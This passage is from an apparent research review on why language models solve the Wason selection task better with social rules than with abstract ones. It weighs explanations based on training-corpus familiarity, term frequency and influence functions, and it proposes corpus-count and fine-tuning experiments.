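The "plausible" direction separates statements the model classifies as true from those it classifies as false. A 16-year-old drinking beer is possible but forbidden, so the checker should look for one. To help with social rules, the signal would therefore also have to represent what is allowed, and Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only truth.

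The strongest reason for doubt is that a model can have little belief bias and still show the selection-task gap. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-14B had almost no belief bias on syllogisms, yet it did clearly better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones in Abe and colleagues' test, even when choosing extra cards wasn't penalized. GPT-OSS-20B is a weaker example because its deontic advantage disappears under that more lenient scoring.

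Nobody appears to have looked for these directions while a model does the selection task. An experimenter could ask about one card at a time, for social and abstract rules, and record the model's activity as it answers whether to turn the card over. Removing the "plausible" direction would be a more informative test than adding it, because adding it might make the model answer yes for every card. If a sense of what is plausible makes social rules easier, removing the direction should lower accuracy on those rules and leave accuracy on the abstract ones about the same.

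## How far the training corpus explains the gap

A language model learns about drinking ages and driving licences from text, so in a loose sense its training corpus must explain most of how it handles them. This explanation is not very informative until we know which text matters. The claim that social rules are easier because they are "familiar from training" may mean any of four things, each of which leads to a different prediction.

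### Four meanings of "familiar from training"

A model may have read the puzzle and its answer in training. If so, it should do well on the published wording and worse on a rewritten version, whatever the rule is about. Some results fit this. For example, GPT-4 scored nine out of ten on the famous vowel rule but failed a seven-card variant. But recall can't favour social rules when neither kind of rule has a printed solution, and the gap also appeared on newly written problems, in all five models that Lampinen and colleagues compared with people and all nine that Abe and colleagues tested.

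If models do better on social rules because they read them in training, they should do well on the rule that drivers must have a licence and badly on the rule that drivers must have a book bag. Most of the evidence is against this. Seals and Shalin detected no effect of familiarity, though their test could have missed a fairly large one. The PaLM 2 models did better on recombined rules, such as doctors needing parachutes, than on realistic ones. The stronger reasoning models solved nearly all of Abe and colleagues' deontic problems, including one with the rule that a visitor must enter a room if the lamp is on. The best evidence in favour is that older models dropped to about chance on rules that contradict the ordinary ones. Knowing an ordinary rule may have hurt those models on problems that contradicted it more than it helped them on problems that repeated it.

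A model may have learned the violation as a named offence, since newspapers write about under-age drinking, fare dodging and unlicensed driving. A model trained on reports of under-age drinking could choose the beer and the 16-year-old because together they make up that offence, without applying the rule in the prompt. It should then give the same answer if the prompt omits the rule or changes it. For example, if the prompt stated that anyone who drinks soda must be 21, the correct cards would be the soda and the 16, but a model relying on the familiar offence would still choose the beer and the 16.

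Chinchilla may have done this with the altered skydiving rule, though matching bias would also explain its answers. Named violations don't explain the gap in general, because models also solved a problem whose violation, a guard failing to unlock a door on a sunny day, has no name. Nobody seems to have compared familiar rules that have a named violation with equally familiar rules that don't, such as the rule that flowers need fertilizer.

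Finally, a model may have copied people's answers, including the wrong ones. If so, it should make mistakes about as often as people do, and on the same problems. The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested fit neither prediction. They chose the two cards named in the rule much less often than people did, and they did not clearly fail on the same rules. Gemma 3 27B is a better candidate for copying, since it chose those two cards, the textbook wrong answer, on nearly every plain descriptive rule. But a model can also reach that answer by matching the cards to words in the rule, without having read people's wrong answers.

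### Copying people or learning what usually holds

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations of why a language model would show content effects. One is that it copies human reasoning. People reason badly about strange premises and write down their conclusions, and the model learns to make the same bad inferences. The other is that it learns what is usually true in the world. Most text describes believable situations, so expecting them helps the model predict the next word, and this expectation carries over to logic problems. People could also acquire content effects in either way, by imitating one another or because most of the situations they reason about are ordinary.

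Both explanations predict that realistic rules will be easier, so the size of the gap doesn't distinguish them, but the errors are more informative. Models that copy should make the same mistakes as people, while models that rely on world knowledge should go wrong wherever a problem leaves out something that ordinary knowledge would usually supply, whether or not people make the same mistake.

The extra cards that reasoning models chose on descriptive rules seem to reflect a lack of world knowledge more than copied human mistakes. The prompt did not specify what was on the backs of the cards, and ordinary knowledge could not fill that gap. The models also had few examples of this mistake to copy, since most of Wason's students chose D and 3 or D alone.

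Changing the training text would be a more direct test, and Lampinen and colleagues call for experiments of this kind. One corpus could keep its descriptions of the world but leave out passages in which people argue, solve puzzles or answer homework questions. If the content effect comes from copying those passages, it should shrink. Another corpus could keep the arguments but change the facts, so that soda is the restricted drink and anyone may buy beer. If the effect comes from learning what usually holds, models should do well on the soda rule and badly on the beer rule. Researchers can afford to train only small models this way, and small models get so few selection-task problems right that a content effect has little room to appear.

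*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on controlled text that included both correct and incorrect solutions to problems. When the errors were random, the largest model gave 59.4% of its probability to the correct solutions, where 50% would mean no preference. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 50.1%. The usual human error on the selection task is also consistent, because people keep choosing p and q. A model trained on right and wrong answers in equal numbers might therefore not learn to favor the right ones, which makes it more plausible that models copy the human error. Real text is more helpful, though, since articles about the puzzle usually explain that choosing D and 3 is a mistake.

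Another way to look for the source is to compare stages of training. After pretraining on a large corpus, most models go through instruction tuning, further training on example requests and good responses. Humans often write those responses, so human errors could enter at this stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and scored it on 32 cognitive biases, including belief bias. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data.

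The selection-task results are consistent with this, since instruction tuning barely changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy on either realistic or arbitrary rules. But pretraining involves more than the corpus. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, and Itzhak and colleagues describe pretraining one model on several corpora as costly and unrealistic. Before instruction tuning, their two models had belief-bias scores close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments and 0.39 on invalid ones, while OLMo scored −0.32 and 0.53. So if the pretrained models already had the bias, it appeared in these scores only after tuning. These results make it less likely that models copy human errors from instruction data. But pretraining text contains both human errors and facts about the world, so the results can't show which of the two the bias comes from.

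### Number frequency and arithmetic

The clearest evidence that reasoning accuracy follows the contents of a corpus comes from arithmetic. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied three models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published their training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They measured the difference between accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers and accuracy on the rarest tenth:

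gap = accuracy(most common 10%) − accuracy(rarest 10%)

After two solved examples, GPT-J answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 points between its accuracy on the most common numbers and on the rarest. It must therefore have been right at least 77% of the time on the most common numbers and at most 23% of the time on the rarest. When the researchers instead counted how often the first number appears within five words of the correct answer, the gap was 89.9 points. On addition, the model answered 88.2% of questions correctly and the gap was 16.8 points. For converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared after eight examples.

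Even the "rare" numbers in the arithmetic results appear in the Pile millions of times, so those results suggest that differences in frequency can matter among common terms. This is relevant to the selection task because, as Seals and Shalin point out, all the words in their problems are common.

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. A likely complication is that small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with training. Social rules have the same problem, since rules that people mention often are usually also sensible and have an obvious purpose.

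The two teams also interpret frequency effects differently. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason would do about as well with rare numbers as with common ones, so the gap casts doubt on whether the models are reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues reply that people are also more accurate about situations they meet often, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. They suggest that abstract reasoning is a matter of degree in both people and models.

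Later studies used better counts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model is more likely to recall facts that appear more often in its corpus, and that this relationship emerges early in training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how simply OLMo models encode relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. This measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms appear together, and at 0.66 and 0.59 with the counts of each term alone. A count for the selection task should therefore measure how often both halves of a rule appear together.

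### Likely tasks and likely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training objective. A program that learns to predict the next word of internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text, on questions whose correct answer is a likely string of words and, to a lesser degree, on questions that are themselves likely text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks where probability should be irrelevant. These are some of GPT-4's results:

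| Task | What varied | Likely version | Unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a cipher | How likely the decoded text is | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How likely the reversed text is | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a cipher | How likely the original text is | 21% | 11% |

The cipher in the table is rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. People use it online to hide spoilers. Moving letters two places is no harder, but it is about 60 times rarer on the internet, and both models did much worse at it.

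The argument for the effect of likely answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer given question) ∝ P(question given answer) × P(answer)

An enciphered message has only one correct decoding, so a perfect estimate of the first factor would be enough to identify it. A model's estimate is never perfect, so several answers remain possible, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary text among them.

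All three kinds of probability could make social rules easier, but the existing studies partly rule out the probability of the answer as an explanation. In the study by Abe and colleagues, the answer to both kinds of rule is a list of card numbers such as "1,4", which is no more likely as text when the cards are about nurses than when they are about spirals. Lampinen and colleagues used whole sentences as answers, but DC-PMI scoring removes most of the difference in how common those sentences are. Answer probability could still matter for models that write out their reasoning, since a sentence about a nurse without gloves is more ordinary than one about a triangle with a spiral behind it.

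The frequency of the task is a better candidate. News stories, laws, complaints and workplace manuals contain many examples of people checking whether someone has broken a rule. Few texts, apart from the puzzle itself, involve working out which objects could refute an arbitrary "if" sentence. On this view, a model is familiar with looking for rule-breakers and could do so even with a rule it has never read.

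McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding the cipher still rose from 47% for the least likely texts to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks at first, but worse on the rare ones when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, it was about as good at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order as into alphabetical order, but it did worse at reverse order when every word on the list began with the letter i.

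Frequency also affected how much o1 wrote before answering. Its accuracy was 100% when it made acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but the second-letter version took far more tokens. A model can therefore score almost perfectly and still be affected by familiarity. Since the best reasoning models solve nearly every deontic problem, including those with odd rules, researchers could compare how long the models reason about a rule that nurses must wear gloves and a rule that they must not.

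### Which documents influence an answer

Counting terms shows what a corpus contains, but not which documents a model learned from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a given document had been left out of training. The study applied them to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

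In the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential training documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For most kinds of mathematical question, a document that influenced the model's response to one question tended to influence its responses to others of the same kind with different numbers, which was generally not true of factual questions. Many of the top documents for the mathematical questions showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

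Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than looking up answers. If the same holds for the selection task, a model would learn how to check for rule-breakers from thousands of passages about licences, tickets and age limits, and could apply that method to a rule about lamps.

The evidence is limited because the sample was a small part of the training data, and the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample included answers to many of the reasoning steps, and the documents containing them were not influential. They also chose questions that the models could already answer at least 80% of the time, ignored instruction tuning and studied only simple mathematics. Nobody appears to have applied the method to the selection task. If models do better because they know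 the particular rule, the drinking problem and the licence problem should have different influential documents. If models have learned to check for rule-breakers in general, the two problems should share many influential documents with each other and fewer with the letter problem.

### A count that nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have counted how often selection-task rules occur in a training corpus and compared the counts with a model's accuracy. Abe and colleagues leave the effect of training data, including exposure to Wason's puzzles, to future work. Lampinen and colleagues say they can't tell which parts of the training data produce the content effects.

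The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B would suit such a study because it shows the gap and its training data is public. In the tests by Abe and colleagues, it solved 36.2% of the deontic problems and 21.2% of the descriptive ones. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes all of the training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, so that a search for an exact phrase takes seconds.

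A study would need a separate count for each meaning of "familiar":

| What may be familiar | What to count for each problem | What to expect if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | Copies and close paraphrases, with answers | Accuracy is high only where copies exist |
| The rule | Passages that connect the two halves | Accuracy rises with the count, for social and non-social rules alike |
| The violation | Passages about someone breaking the rule, especially under a set name | Accuracy rises with this count among rules that are equally common |
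| Human answers | Passages in which people choose cards, sorted by the cards chosen | The model's wrong answers resemble the ones in the corpus |

Raw counts would favour rules made of common words. A better measure divides the number of sentences that contain both halves of a rule by the number expected by chance:

association = N × c(p and q) / (c(p) × c(q))

N is the number of sentences in the corpus and c is the number that contain a term. Suppose that, in a million sentences, "driving" appears in 2,000 and "licence" in 1,000. They would be expected to appear together in two sentences by chance. If they appear together in 300, the association is 300/2 = 150.

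Exact search would miss most statements of a rule, because people can phrase it in so many ways. It can also return unrelated text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) searched several corpora for a paraphrase of part of a rule from an invented language. Each corpus had at most four matches, and the ones the researchers could see were about embroidery patterns and email links. Counting how often a rule appears would therefore require listing many phrasings of it and reading a sample of the matches.

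The analysis could then predict whether the model solves each problem:

log-odds(correct) = a + b × social + c × log(1 + rule count) + d × log(1 + violation count)

"Social" is 1 for social rules and 0 for others, so b measures the advantage of social rules. If familiarity explains the gap, b should fall to about zero once the equation includes the counts. But b could stay above zero even if familiarity explained the whole gap, because the counts measure familiarity only roughly.

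The existing problems are too few to test whether a rule's frequency in the training corpus predicts accuracy. There are only 20 basic rules of each kind, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 rules of each kind. Most of the current rules are also so odd that their corpus counts would be close to zero.

OLMo 2 is also an awkward model to study because its deontic advantage isn't quite the one that needs explaining. If knowing about violations helped it, it should have been better on deontic rules at finding the card that the rule doesn't name but that could break it. On rules without a "not" in the consequent, it turned over that card only 25% of the time for deontic rules, compared with 32.5% for descriptive ones. Its advantage came partly from rules that name the forbidden action, where it always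 chose the right second card, and partly from never choosing the irrelevant card that shows a deontic rule's condition isn't met. Step-by-step prompting raised its scores, which would at least give the analysis more correct answers.

Even a strong correlation would need an experiment to back it up, and grammar research offers an example. English speakers say "explain the problem to me" and avoid "explain me the problem", perhaps because they keep hearing the first. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) first reported a correlation of 0.79 across 80 verbs, then found that fine-tuning models on text with more of the conventional form made them avoid the other form more.

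For the selection task, researchers could invent several hundred regulations, such as one requiring visitors to a glasshouse to carry a brass token, and randomly assign each to one of three groups. They would then fine-tune a model on passages that state the rules in the first group, passages about people breaking the rules in the second, and passages that only use the same words as the rules in the third. Because the assignment is random, any difference in accuracy between the groups would come from the added text.

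### Arguments against a pure familiarity account

The main argument against explaining the gap purely by familiarity is that models can solve social problems about rules they can't have read. People who favour familiarity can reasonably reply that the sentence pattern is still common, and the results of Ruis and colleagues make this reply more plausible. But a model that has learned from many examples how obligations work, and can apply this to a new case, has something like the permission schema that Cheng and Holyoak attributed to people. Familiarity then explains where the ability came from, but the model is still reasoning about the rule.

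Results with made-up words also count against the familiarity explanation. The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested did better on nonsense rules than on arbitrary ones. The wording may explain that, but a different task produced a similar result. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) had models work out hidden rules in text games, with either meaningful or invented words. The choice of words made no difference to GPT-5.4 mini's performance, while Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with invented words on one family of games and about the same on the other. A defender of the familiarity explanation could answer that working out a rule by trial and error is different from checking one, and that meaningful words can mislead a player, for example by suggesting that defeating a guardian requires a weapon.

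The abstract rules aren't especially unfamiliar either. The letter-and-number puzzle is famous, and a training corpus usually contains a lot of computer code, which is full of "if" statements about arbitrary things. If exposure to conditionals were enough, abstract rules should be easy. One possible explanation for the gap is that programs mostly run conditionals forwards, from p to q, while text about social rules often starts with someone who lacks q and works back to whether they did p. This would explain why models have trouble with the not-q card on abstract rules, but it's a conjecture, which the corpus count could test.

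The effect of presentation is harder to explain by what is in the training corpus. When Seals and Shalin described the fronts or backs of the cards, realistic rules lost their advantage over switched ones, though the rules were as familiar as before. McCoy and colleagues expect models to be sensitive to wording because an unusual prompt is unlikely text. That may explain the result, but familiarity would then have to apply to the whole prompt, not just the rule.

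Each of these replies broadens the idea of familiarity and makes it harder to refute. If familiarity covers the rule, the violation, the sentence pattern, the act of checking and the style of the prompt, some part of it will fit almost any result. To test the broad version, researchers could train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain sentences about what people must do. If the model trained without those sentences still did better on social-rule problems than on abstract ones, even the broadest account based on exposure to such sentences would be wrong.
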